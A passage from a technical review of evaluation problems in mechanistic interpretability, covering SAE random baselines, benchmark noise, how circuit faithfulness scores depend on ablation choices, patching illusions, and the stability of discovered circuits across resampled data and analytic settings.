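These figures take the best baseline for each metric. No one baseline matched the trained SAE throughout, as the averages over three seeds show:

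| SAE | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues made 30 comparisons per metric, across three model layers, two SAE designs and two ways of drawing the random numbers. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on variance explained, 21 on sparse probing and 20 on causal editing. Each SAE had three seeds, so the tests could easily have missed real differences in the other comparisons. "Match" is therefore too strong a word for the overall result, although the gaps between learned and random features are much smaller than one would hope.

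The baselines that came closest were also only partly random. Interpretability scores and sparse probing both depend on which text activates a feature, which the encoder determines. Two of the three baselines have a trained encoder. When the encoder was random, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7 for interpretability.

Training can still partly align a soft-frozen decoder with the model's features. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its random start r can be written as 0.8r + 0.6u, where training chooses the perpendicular direction u. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, r is almost perpendicular to any given feature of the model, so the direction can reach a similarity of about 0.6 with a real feature. Korznikov and colleagues partly answer this objection with a stricter minimum similarity of 0.95, which limits the alignment to about 0.31. Under this constraint, the score for causal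 editing fell only from 0.73 to 0.68 and the score for sparse probing from 0.66 to 0.64.

Another reason some of the close results mean little is that neither kind of SAE was much use for the task. At layer 19, the trained SAE scored 0.51 for causal editing and the baselines scored between 0.49 and 0.51. The score averages success at changing the target fact with success at preserving the others, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5.

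A synthetic test also supports the paper's case. Korznikov and colleagues generated activations from 3,200 known features and checked whether SAEs of the right size could find them. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance. But three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, mainly the most common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations well without finding the right features.

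Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". They recommend training all three baselines alongside any new design, using several seeds where possible, and examining the gap between the design and the baselines separately for each metric. This takes more compute than running a null for a probe, since each SAE took about 12 hours to train on one high-end GPU.

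### How far to trust the SAE benchmarks

A gap of 0.03 between an SAE and its baseline is informative only if the metric can reliably detect a difference that small. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited the metrics in SAEBench, the standard collection of SAE tests. In one part of the audit, Chanin scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds. He then calculated that two single runs must differ by about 3.93 times the standard deviation of those five scores for the difference to be significant at the 5% level.

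| Metric | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, one feature, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Sparse probing, one feature, 113 datasets ("sae-probes") | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Causal editing (overall score) | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 features removed | 0.094 | 0.083 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 500 features removed | 0.351 | 0.086 |

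By this standard, a single run of each SAE could not have established Korznikov and colleagues' gap of 0.03 in sparse probing, which is one reason to average several runs. Their interpretability gap came from single runs but is above the 0.016 threshold, so the trained SAE probably had a small advantage. This comparison is rough because the two studies scored different SAEs. The thresholds also leave out the variation from retraining an SAE, which can be much larger. In Korznikov and colleagues' results, the trained SAE's causal editing score had a standard deviation of 0.049 across seeds.

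The last two metrics in the table have worse problems than noise. Targeted probe perturbation removes the features tied to one category, such as a profession, and checks that the probe for that category loses more accuracy than probes for other categories. Spurious correlation removal starts with a biased probe, such as one trained on data where all the doctors are men, and measures how much removing gender features reduces the bias. With 500 features removed, both scores fell as an SAE trained, so an early version scored better than the finished one.

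Chanin also tested the metrics on synthetic activations built from 16,384 known features. The tests included a perfect SAE, built directly from those features. This is the opposite of a null baseline, since a sound metric should give it the top score. At its default setting, spurious correlation removal ranked the perfect SAE below 11 of 35 trained ones. Targeted probe perturbation scores barely correlated with how well an SAE's directions matched the true features. Chanin advises against using either metric.

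Sparse probing tracked the true quality of the synthetic SAEs, and the version with 113 datasets was the most reliable metric in the audit. But most metrics did not reliably distinguish SAEs that differed in one setting. Chanin trained four variants of one design with three seeds each, and only 7 of 34 metrics showed a difference between variants that clearly exceeded the noise. Four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several of the other 27 metrics, including the standard one-feature version of sparse probing, a different variant scored best with each seed.

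## Changing the ablation and the metric in a circuit test

A circuit can score higher than random circuits of the same size even when much of its score depends on how researchers switched off the rest of the model. The clearest evidence comes from a circuit in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Attention heads move information from one position in the text to another.

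### The IOI circuit and its score

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, so the paper calls the task indirect object identification (IOI). The model gives the right name a higher probability than the repeated one in 99.3% of such sentences.

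They traced this behaviour to a circuit of 26 attention heads. One group of heads detects that "John" has appeared twice. A second group passes on that signal, which turns a third group's attention away from "John". The third group copies the remaining name, "Mary", to the output.

To score the circuit, Wang and colleagues ran the model on IOI sentences and replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with an average. They computed the averages on sentences with the same templates but three unrelated names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". These "ABC" sentences keep the grammar but repeat no name, so they have no right answer. Averages over the IOI sentences themselves would have preserved some of the information the task needs, such as that one name is repeated.

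The faithfulness score is the share of the full model's logit difference that the circuit recovers:

faithfulness = (circuit's logit difference / full model's logit difference) × 100%

The full model's average logit difference was 3.56 and the circuit fell short by 0.46, so the circuit recovered about 87%. A score above 100% means that the circuit favors the right name by a larger logit difference than the full model does, and a score below 0% means that the circuit gives the wrong name the higher logit.

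Wang and colleagues' own checks showed that a high score does not show that a circuit is complete. They tested a smaller circuit that left out the "backup" heads, which copy names only when the usual heads are missing, and some heads that push against the right answer. Its logit difference came within 0.1 of the full model's, or about 97% of it, which was closer than the 26-head circuit came. Yet the model can use the heads it left out. Removing all the usual name-copying heads lowered the full model's logit difference by only 5%, which shows that the backups matter. Even the 26-head circuit was incomplete. When the team searched for the most damaging heads to remove from both the circuit and the full model, they found a set whose removal made the two logit differences differ by 3.09.

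### Six choices in one test

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) asked how much a score like 87% depends on the procedure in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. They divided an ablation test into six choices.

| Choice | Main options | Used for the 87% |
|---|---|---|
| Granularity | Layers, attention heads, neurons or SAE features | Attention heads |
| Component | Nodes, edges or whole paths from input to output | Nodes |
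| Replacement value | Zero, mean, resampled or noise | Mean over ABC sentences |
| Token positions | Every position, or only those the circuit does not use | Only those the circuit does not use |
| Direction | Damage a clean run, or restore a corrupted one | Damage a clean run |
| Set | The circuit, or everything outside it | Everything outside it |

A node is a component's whole output, which is an input to many later components. An edge is the connection from one component to another. Ablating a node changes the value that every later component receives, while ablating an edge changes it for only one. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of edges but tested it by ablating nodes.

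A resampled value comes from one corrupted prompt, while a mean is taken over many. Both keep what is constant across the prompts, such as the grammar of a template, and remove what varies.

The last two choices determine what a good circuit should do. If researchers ablate the circuit in a clean run, performance should drop sharply, but it should stay largely intact if they ablate everything else. If they instead run a corrupted prompt and restore the circuit's clean activations, performance should recover. But Miller and colleagues point out that the clean signal can then also travel through connections outside the circuit, so this is a less exact test of the circuit alone.

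Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made all six choices the same way. This made scores from different papers hard to compare, even when all were called "faithfulness".

### How far the score moved

Miller and colleagues then varied the test while keeping the IOI circuit fixed. Ablating edges gave much higher scores than ablating nodes. Ablating with resampled values gave lower scores than ablating with means, although the difference was statistically significant only for nodes. Ablating at every token position, instead of leaving the positions that the circuit uses intact, also lowered the scores.

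Some combinations scored above 100% and others below 0%. The most worrying case is edge ablation at specific token positions, since it most closely matches the circuit Wang and colleagues proposed. Its median score was well over 100%, meaning the circuit favored the right name more strongly than the full model did.

Two smaller details also changed the score. Sentences that name the repeated person first, like "When John and Mary went to the store, John...", scored higher than those that name them second. Scores also rose with the number of ABC sentences in the mean. In a forum post also titled *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*, the team reports that it needed only about four prompts to reproduce the 87%. The team hypothesizes that a mean over so few prompts still contains traces of particular names, which push the model towards particular wrong answers.

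Miller and colleagues found similar sensitivity in two other circuits. One completes Python documentation in a four-layer model, and it scored much better with mean edge ablation than with resampled edges. The other is part of how Pythia-2.8B recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When they ablated the whole model with means, it was right about a third of the time, the rate expected from random guessing among three sports. With resampled values, it was never right, because the replacement activations always came from an athlete in a different sport. The circuit also scored 0% in the resampled test. This result does not refute the original study, which aimed to locate where recall happens and did not claim to find the full circuit.

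### Averaging over prompts

The order of the arithmetic can change a score even when every activation stays the same. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts and then took the ratio. The alternative is to work out a percentage for each prompt and then average the percentages. Suppose a test has two prompts:

| | Full model | Circuit | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
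| Prompt 1 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 75% |
| Prompt 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 200% |
| Average | 2.25 | 2.0 | 137.5% |

The ratio of the averages is 2.0 / 2.25, or 89%, while the average of the ratios is 137.5%. The first method gives more weight to prompts on which the full model has a strong preference. In the second method, a prompt on which the model barely prefers either name can dominate the average, because its ratio divides by a number close to zero. Miller and colleagues also got much higher scores for the IOI circuit with the second method, and a few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent.

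The ratio of averages is steadier, but it hides errors that cancel. In the example, the circuit's logit difference is 1.0 too low on one prompt and 0.5 too high on the other. The average absolute error is 0.75, a third of the full model's average logit difference, but the score of 89% suggests an error of only 11%.

This kind of cancellation seems to affect the IOI circuit. Even with the ablation method fixed, scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts, and they recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average.

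### A model whose circuit is known

Nobody knows GPT-2's true circuit, so it is difficult to say which score is right. Miller and colleagues therefore turned to tiny transformers that a program called Tracr compiles from code, with no training. One reads a string of letters and outputs, at each position, the proportion of letters so far that are "x". For the string "y, x, z, x, w", the correct output is 0, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, 0.4.

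The relevant part of the model has one early processing step, one attention head and an output. An edge also runs directly from the input to the attention head, which uses it only for the position of each letter.

Whether this edge belongs to the circuit depends on the ablation. Replacing its activation with zeros removes the position information and the model fails, so the edge belongs. Resampling the activation from another string keeps the position information, because the third letter is still third. The output then does not change, and the edge appears unnecessary.

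This explains an earlier result by Conmy and colleagues, who tested three algorithms for finding circuits automatically and found that none fully recovered the "true" circuit. The algorithms used resampling or an approximation to it, but the "true" circuit was made up of the edges that matter under zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues ran edge-based versions of the algorithms and defined the "true" circuit using resampling, all three recovered it perfectly.

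### Whether two ablations ask two questions

One reply to these results is that two ablations may disagree because they test different things. Miller and colleagues largely take this view. For the IOI task, zero ablation tests which components the model needs to recognise that a name should come next and to choose the right one. Mean ablation over ABC sentences assumes that a name comes next and tests which components choose it.

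The effect of mean ablation can also depend on the dataset used to compute the mean. A commenter on the team's LessWrong post noted that a mean over general web text would also remove the information that a name should come next, so it would act much like zero ablation here. The commenter called "mean ablation" underspecified unless the researcher names the dataset, and the reply acknowledged that the post's wording was imprecise.

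The reply works well for the compiled model, where both circuits are correct answers to clear questions. It may also explain some of the gap between results from mean ablation and resampling. In the athlete example, mean ablation tests whether the circuit can work without help from the rest of the model, and resampling tests whether it can also overcome a signal for the wrong sport.

This argument is much less convincing for the other differences. No scientific question specifically requires a mean over four prompts, and the order of averaging and the mix of templates don't change what the circuit has to do on any prompt. If these choices move a score from below 100% to well above it, the score is a poor measurement, and describing the task more carefully won't fix it.

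### What later studies kept and changed

The 2024 result has held up in newer models. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) found circuits by resampling from corrupted prompts and then tested them with mean ablation. Two of its Python documentation circuits, in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, fell to zero accuracy, while one in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92. The paper suggests that sensitivity to the ablation method grows with the number of edges ablated. If so, the smallest circuits, which are the easiest to understand, depend most on that method.

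Some findings survive a change of ablation. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied models that learn from examples in the prompt to add one to every sum. Ablating certain heads made the model return to ordinary addition, whether the replacement was zero, a mean or a value matched to the individual prompt. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) searched for the backup heads in the IOI circuit under four kinds of replacement. Its new ranking method had an AUROC between 0.941 and 0.974. The standard method, which ablates one head at a time, ranged from 0.603 with zeros to 0.753 with means, so a paper that reported only means would have made it look considerably better than one that reported only zeros.

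Researchers have also changed the score. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate circuits, says that papers often define faithfulness ad hoc. It separates two goals and measures each over a range of circuit sizes. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and zero is best. Suppose one method's circuits score 0.7 at a small size and 1.3 at a large one, and another method's score 1.0 at both. If the sizes count equally, both methods have a CPR of 1.0, but the first has a CMD of 0.3 and the second 0. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a competition that used both measures. CMD penalises scores above 1, but if each point on the curve is an average over prompts, opposite errors on different prompts can still cancel.

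Some papers have also changed the zero point of the scale. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) subtracts the score of a fully ablated model from both the top and the bottom of the ratio. If the full model scores 4.0, the circuit 3.0 and the fully ablated model 1.0, the older formula gives 3 / 4, or 75%, and the newer one gives (3 − 1) / (4 − 1), or 67%. The newer formula is fairer because it gives the circuit no credit for what the model would score without it, but the two percentages are not comparable.

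There is still no standard ablation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zeros in its main experiments and repeats them with means, because zero is an arbitrary value for the model. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) uses resampling but treats the result as an upper bound on what the circuit could do alone. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) prefers means because they led to much more complete circuits than activation patching did. It also reports that a stricter test, which draws replacements from the full range of the training text, was much harder to pass. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) reports the effects of removing a fixed set of heads and of patching them in each direction. This last approach seems best because it shows how much the effect depends on the choice of intervention.

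### Patching a single direction

Researchers can also patch one direction within a component's activations and leave the rest alone. If v is a direction of length one, p is the original activation's value along v and p′ is the value from another prompt, then:

patched activation = original activation + (p′ − p)v

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that this patch can change the output through a pathway the model does not normally use. Its toy network takes a number x and computes three hidden values, h1 = x, h2 = 0 and h3 = x. The output is 2h2 + h3, which equals x. Only h3 carries the signal, because h1 is disconnected from the output and h2, which could affect the output, is dormant at 0.

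Suppose a researcher runs the network on x = 1 and patches from x = 5, along the direction halfway between h1 and h2:

1. The hidden values are (1, 0, 1) for the first input and (5, 0, 5) for the second.
2. The direction is v = (0.71, 0.71, 0). The two inputs differ by 2.83 along it, and all of that difference comes from h1.
3. The patch adds 2.83v, which raises both h1 and h2 by 2. The hidden values become (3, 2, 1).
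4. The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

The network behaves as if its input were 5, although h3 still holds the original 1. The patch has used the variation in h1 to switch on h2. Someone who saw only the output might conclude that the network stores its input in v.

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small. They trained a direction in layer 8's MLP, the part of the layer that processes each token position separately, to encode the order of the two names in an IOI sentence. Wang and colleagues had found no significant role for this MLP. It has 3,072 activations but writes to only 768 dimensions, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in its activation space have no effect on its output.

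For comparison, they trained a second direction in the residual stream, the running total to which every component adds its output. They then patched between sentences with the names in opposite orders. A fall of 100% in the logit difference would remove the model's preference for the right name, and a larger fall would reverse it.

| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers flipped |
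|---|---|---|
| Trained direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The MLP direction lost most of its effect once the part that cannot influence the output was removed, and patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened the right answer. The residual stream direction passed both checks, although "disconnected" is only approximate there, because it means disconnected from the three main name-copying heads, not from every later component. The team also found an MLP direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so the effect does not require the MLP to have learned anything about names.

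Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the MLP might instead contain two real signals about name order that normally cancel, and that the patch might separate them. They think this is unlikely, partly because of the random-weights result and partly because such exact cancellation would have to be common.

### The reply by Wu and colleagues

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion". Several of them had developed the training method Makelov and colleagues used to find the directions. They argue that activations naturally vary in ways that later components ignore, so even a faithful direction can have a disconnected part.

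Wu and colleagues' main example is the toy network's h3, which everyone agrees carries the signal. Removing its disconnected part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). When they patch from 5 into 1 along this vector, they get 1.8 instead of 5, so only 20% of the effect remains. They conclude that the test would reject a direction that is plainly correct.

But that 20% comes from patching with the remaining vector at its length of 0.45, when the patching formula requires a length of one. Wu and colleagues note that Makelov and colleagues' code does rescale the vector, and say that this would make the problem worse. In fact, rescaling removes the problem. The patch then adds (0, 1.6, 0.8), the hidden values become (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5, so none of the effect is lost. The misleading direction also passes the rescaled test, because this network's output is a single number and only one line in its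 hidden space can affect it. The toy network is therefore too simple to show whether the test works.

Wu and colleagues' objection to the metric is stronger. The MLP direction lowered the logit difference by 46.7% but flipped only 4.2% of the answers, which they regard as a failure to find any relevant structure. They point out that a fall from 50.5% to 50.25% in the probability of the right name would lower the logit difference by about 50%. That is an extreme case, however. On a prompt with the average logit difference of 3.5, a fall of 46.7% reduces the odds in favour of the right name from about 33:1 to about 6:1. Makelov and colleagues argue that this is a lot for one component, since three such components together would flip the answer.

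Wu and colleagues also criticise a second experiment by Makelov and colleagues, which used patches to change a model's answers about facts, such as where the Eiffel Tower is. The experiment fitted each direction to one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so it may provide little evidence about how the model recalls facts in general. The criticism is fair, but it doesn't apply to the IOI experiment, which tested on new names, places and templates.

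The two teams disagree more about how to describe GPT-2 than about the model itself. When Wu and colleagues repeated the IOI experiment, patching in the MLP flipped 4% of answers and patching in the residual stream flipped 70%. They concluded that the MLP carries hardly any information about name order, and they call the patching effect a fact about how networks work. They may be right, but it would still be wrong to take the 46.7% as evidence that the MLP stores the order of the names.

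### Which variants to run and report

The first step is to make the test match the claim. Miller and colleagues recommend edge ablation for a circuit described as a set of edges, and position-specific ablation for one that names token positions. Choices that the claim doesn't settle need more than one test. For a circuit like IOI, testing every combination of nodes or edges, mean or resampled values, and specific or all positions takes only eight tests. Zero ablation is worth adding if the circuit is also claimed to recognise what kind of answer is needed.

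A report should then give:

- all six ablation choices, along with the dataset and the number of prompts behind any mean
- the raw logit differences for the full model, the circuit and the fully ablated model, so that readers can compute either version of the score
- the ratio of averages, the spread across single prompts and the share of prompts the circuit answers correctly
- separate scores for each prompt template
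- the score of random circuits of the same size under each ablation
- the effect of ablating the circuit itself, which can reveal backups outside it.

Scores above 100% should be reported without capping them at 100%. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) reports them as overshoot. It also calls its results "reconstruction circuits" because they depend on the clean and corrupted runs chosen for the comparison and may not show how the model normally produces the behaviour.

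If a test patches a single direction, the report should also include results from patching the whole component and from patching the direction without its disconnected part, as well as the share of answers flipped. The direction needs to be tested on prompts that were not used to train it. Makelov and colleagues recommend looking in the residual stream first, because a patch there has less room to open a new pathway.

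These tests keep the circuit fixed, so they do not show whether the same circuit would emerge from new data or how it behaves on unfamiliar inputs. If the results disagree, the researcher should not pick the highest score. When they disagree because the tests address different questions, as zero and mean ablation do, the researcher can state the question in the claim, as in "given that the next word is a name, these heads choose which one". When they disagree because of the number of prompts in a mean or the order of averaging, the researcher should use more prompts and report the full range of scores.

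## Repeating the analysis over data samples and defensible settings

Researchers have to repeat the discovery process itself to find out whether someone else would have found the same circuit. They can keep the settings fixed and change the data, or run the analysis under many combinations of settings.

### Rerunning on new samples

The standard way to change the data is the bootstrap:

1. Draw a new dataset of the same size from the original prompts, with replacement, so that some prompts appear twice and others not at all.
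2. Run the whole pipeline on it, including any step that picks a layer or a threshold.
3. Repeat this about 100 times, changing the random seed as well if the method uses one.
4. Compare every pair of results.

For circuits, the usual comparison is Jaccard overlap:

J = edges in both circuits / edges in either circuit

Two circuits of 100 edges that share 80 have 120 different edges between them, so their Jaccard overlap, J, is 80/120, or 0.67. This is lower than the fraction of each circuit's edges that are shared, which is 0.8. For circuits of the same size, that fraction is 2J/(1 + J), so a J of 0.8 means that they share 89% of their edges. Differences in size also lower J. A 100-edge circuit that lies entirely inside a 1,000-edge circuit has a J of only 0.1.

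Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, applied the bootstrap to GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-1B. They used the IOI task, a subject–verb agreement task, and a "greater-than" task in which the model has to complete a year that is later than the one in the prompt. For discovery, they used edge attribution patching (EAP) and several of its variants. EAP estimates the importance of every edge from gradients instead of patching each edge in turn.

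Edge scores are unstable even before a circuit is selected from them. In GPT-2 small, the team had enough compute to patch each edge exactly on each prompt. An edge's effect typically varied across prompts with a standard deviation of about half its mean. When the team used EAP to estimate the effects, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. Discovery methods average these scores and keep the edges with the highest averages, so a small change in the data can move an edge into or out of the circuit.

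| What changed | Mean Jaccard overlap | Mean circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resamples | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| New datasets from the same generator | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the mechanism is more robust to rewording than to sampling noise. But bootstrap resamples should differ about as much as fresh datasets of the same size do, so the gap between the table's first two rows is odd. The paraphrase figures also leave out the agreement task. The table is still good evidence of instability, but these two problems make it a weak basis for judging which kind of change matters most.

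The team then kept the data fixed and changed the settings. On the IOI task in the instruction-tuned Llama model, one configuration produced a circuit whose overlap with the most typical one was 0.071. The two circuits had nine and six edges and shared only one. However, the IOI circuits from all seven configurations disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts, so it is not very surprising that they also failed to match each other. The greater-than task is a fairer test because six of its seven circuits had an error of about 20%. The most typical circuit was one of these six, and its overlap with the other five ranged from 0.086 to 0.571.

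Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose calling a circuit stable only if its mean overlap across at least 100 resamples is above 0.8. Their own bootstrap average is well below 0.8.

### Different edges, same behaviour

Low overlap shows that the list of edges is unstable, but the mechanism may still be the same. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) ran one discovery method on GPT-2 small with 12 random seeds. The circuits were almost identical in size and faithfulness, yet pairs overlapped by only about 0.5 to 0.7. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) offers a theoretical reason. A large model contains so many possible circuits that some with few edges in common will produce nearly the same output, if the edges' contributions are roughly additive.

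*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested whether different circuits for the same task are interchangeable. The researchers used the task of copying a token from earlier in a random sequence, and extracted separate circuits for rare and common tokens in five Pythia models. Even for tokens of the same frequency, the overlap between repeated extractions was 0.795 in the smallest model and 0.385 in the largest.

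The researchers then added the edges found only in one frequency band's circuits to the core shared by all the circuits. The gain on other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on the edges' own band, whereas specialised edges should have helped mainly with their own. A paper that compared only the edges would have reported separate mechanisms for rare and common words. Most of these edges were also unstable, with only 1% to 2% appearing in all three extractions, compared with 57% to 82% of core edges. Keeping only the edges chosen in most extractions raised accuracy by about five percentage points.

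Whether a result counts as stable depends on the claim. *CircuitSteer* (2026) built steering vectors from circuits found in two resampled datasets. The circuits' edges overlapped by 0.58 on one task and 0.77 on the other, but the vectors were nearly the same, with cosine similarities of 0.90 to 0.97. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026), a study of protein models, kept only the components that appeared in at least four of five runs. In one model, this left 149 of 180 attention heads but only 3,394 of 9,461 neurons. For that model, a claim about which heads matter would be better supported than one about which neurons matter.

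Edge lists can be stable too. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), which studies how models distinguish animate from inanimate things, reports overlaps of 0.8 to 1.0 across three seeds and different subsets of data. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) reports that the overlap between repeated runs on vision models rose steadily with dataset size.

### A steadier score for edges

One response to the variance is to improve the way the method scores edges. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, start from EAP-IG, the variant that Méloux and colleagues mainly used. EAP-IG moves the input from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in small steps and measures the gradient at each step:

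EAP-IG score = total change in the edge's activation × average gradient

Their replacement, conductance-based EAP (CEAP), weights each gradient by how far the activation moved during that step:

CEAP score = sum over steps of (gradient × change in activation during the step)

Suppose an edge's activation rises by 3 in the first step and by 1 in the second, and the gradients are 1 and 5. EAP-IG multiplies the total change by the average gradient, which gives 4 × 3 = 12. CEAP multiplies the change by the gradient at each step and adds the results, which gives (3 × 1) + (1 × 5) = 8, the edge's actual contribution. EAP-IG overstates the contribution because the gradient was larger in the step where the activation changed less.

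For each task, the team drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000 and compared the circuits found with each set. Across four models, CEAP's circuits overlapped with one another at least as much as EAP-IG's did, at similar faithfulness. The team ran each sentence template separately, so the results show that CEAP stabilises the circuit against new examples of the same kind of sentence.

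A circuit found on one kind of sentence may not carry over to another. Wu, Tonin and Cevher found a separate circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 prompts. The circuits for the agreement task fell into two groups according to template. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, but circuits from different groups shared almost no edges. Wu, Tonin and Cevher conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because people can phrase a task in endless ways. Training models with sparse weights did not clearly solve the problem, because it increased the overlap between circuits for different tasks as well as between circuits for different templates.

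This seems compatible with the overlap of 0.799 for paraphrased datasets, because an average over many templates can be stable even if it describes no single prompt well. But inferring different mechanisms from different edges failed in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. Wu, Tonin and Cevher do report a case in which a circuit that promoted plural verbs on one prompt promoted singular verbs on another. One case is weak evidence, and testing each template's circuit on every other template would settle the question.

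### A guarantee for small changes to the data

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, kept only the components that were found consistently across resampled data. Their procedure, which works with any discovery method, deletes each example with a fixed probability, runs the method on what remains, and repeats this 1,000 times. It includes a component in the circuit if it appears in more than 95% of the runs and excludes it if it appears in fewer than 5%. It abstains on the rest, which are also left out of the circuit.

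The vote comes with a guarantee. If τ is the voting threshold and p is the probability of deleting an example, it covers up to r insertions, deletions or substitutions, where r is:

log(1.5 − τ) / log(p), rounded down

The defaults for image models are τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, which give 1.17, so the guarantee covers a change to one example. Covering five changes at the same threshold requires deleting about 90% of the data in each run, which can leave too little for the discovery method to work with, especially if the dataset is small.

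Anani and colleagues describe the certified circuit as provably unchanged under such edits, which is stronger than the formula supports. Suppose a component wins 95% of the votes and someone replaces one example. The 60% of runs that don't include that example come out the same, so the component can lose at most 40 percentage points. That leaves it with at least 55%, which is still a majority, but it might miss the 95% threshold and drop out of a circuit certified on the new data. A component on which the procedure had abstained might also enter the circuit.

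Certified circuits still perform well in practice. In ResNet-101, an image classifier, they reached 95% accuracy on ImageNet photographs, compared with 83% for ordinary circuits, and used about half as many components. On three language tasks in GPT-2 small, they matched the accuracy of EAP-IG circuits with 38% to 75% fewer edges. The procedure took only about 2.4 times as long as a single run because it reuses stored computations.

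The guarantee says nothing about other choices. A circuit certified with one metric and one type of ablation might look quite different with another.

### Rerunning over a grid of settings

A specification is one complete set of analytic choices, each of which a competent researcher could defend. Psychologists developed methods for running an analysis under many specifications and reporting the whole distribution of results, under the names multiverse analysis and specification-curve analysis. For an interpretability result, the procedure is:

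1. List the choices and the defensible options for each.
2. Write a fixed rule that turns each result into a conclusion, such as "mostly in the early layers".
3. Decide how much agreement is enough and when to discard a run.
4. Publish all of this with a date before running anything, which is called pre-registration.
5. Run the grid and count the conclusions.

Pre-registration matters because someone who has seen the results can nearly always find a reason to drop an awkward setting.

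The flip rate summarises the counts. It is the chance that two specifications, picked at random, give different conclusions. If N specifications give a conclusion and n of them give conclusion c, then:

flip rate = 1 − [sum over c of n(n − 1)] / [N(N − 1)]

Suppose researchers run ten analyses to locate a behaviour, and five find it in the early layers, three in the late layers and two in the middle. The sum is (5 × 4) + (3 × 2) + (2 × 1) = 28, and N(N − 1) is 90, so the flip rate is 1 − 28/90, or 0.69. The most even split possible (4, 3 and 3) would give 0.73, so these analyses disagree almost as much as they can. Researchers who ran only one of them would have had an even chance of reporting "early layers", and their result would not have shown the disagreement.

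### Mahale's 15,840 specifications

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, used this method to ask whether circuit evidence could be useful to a regulator. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to file technical documentation, including "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms". It also gives people affected by certain automated decisions a right to an explanation. Mahale assumes that a filing is useful only if a second analyst, using the same system and tool, would file something compatible.

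The test case was the IOI task in GPT-2 small. Mahale took every option from a published implementation and wrote code that turned each circuit into a statement about where most of it lies (early, middle or late layers) and its size (sparse, moderate or distributed). In the plan, Mahale set a flip rate of 20% as the threshold for instability. Mahale drafted two abstracts in advance, one for each outcome.

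| Choice | Options | Flip rate with this choice fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation metric | 4 | 59.4% |
| Ablation type | 7 | 70.1% |
| Discovery objective | 7 | 70.2% |
| Size threshold | 3 | 70.7% |
| Source of corrupted prompts | 4 | 70.9% |
| Prompt variant | 2 | 72.3% |
| Seed (which prompts to sample) | 5 | 73.1% |

The plan contained 18,480 specifications. One discovery objective crashed on every run, and Mahale did not fix it because the study was also testing the software. That left 15,840 specifications. In 8,279 of these (52.3%), no circuit met the size threshold rule, so the remaining 7,561 produced a claim.

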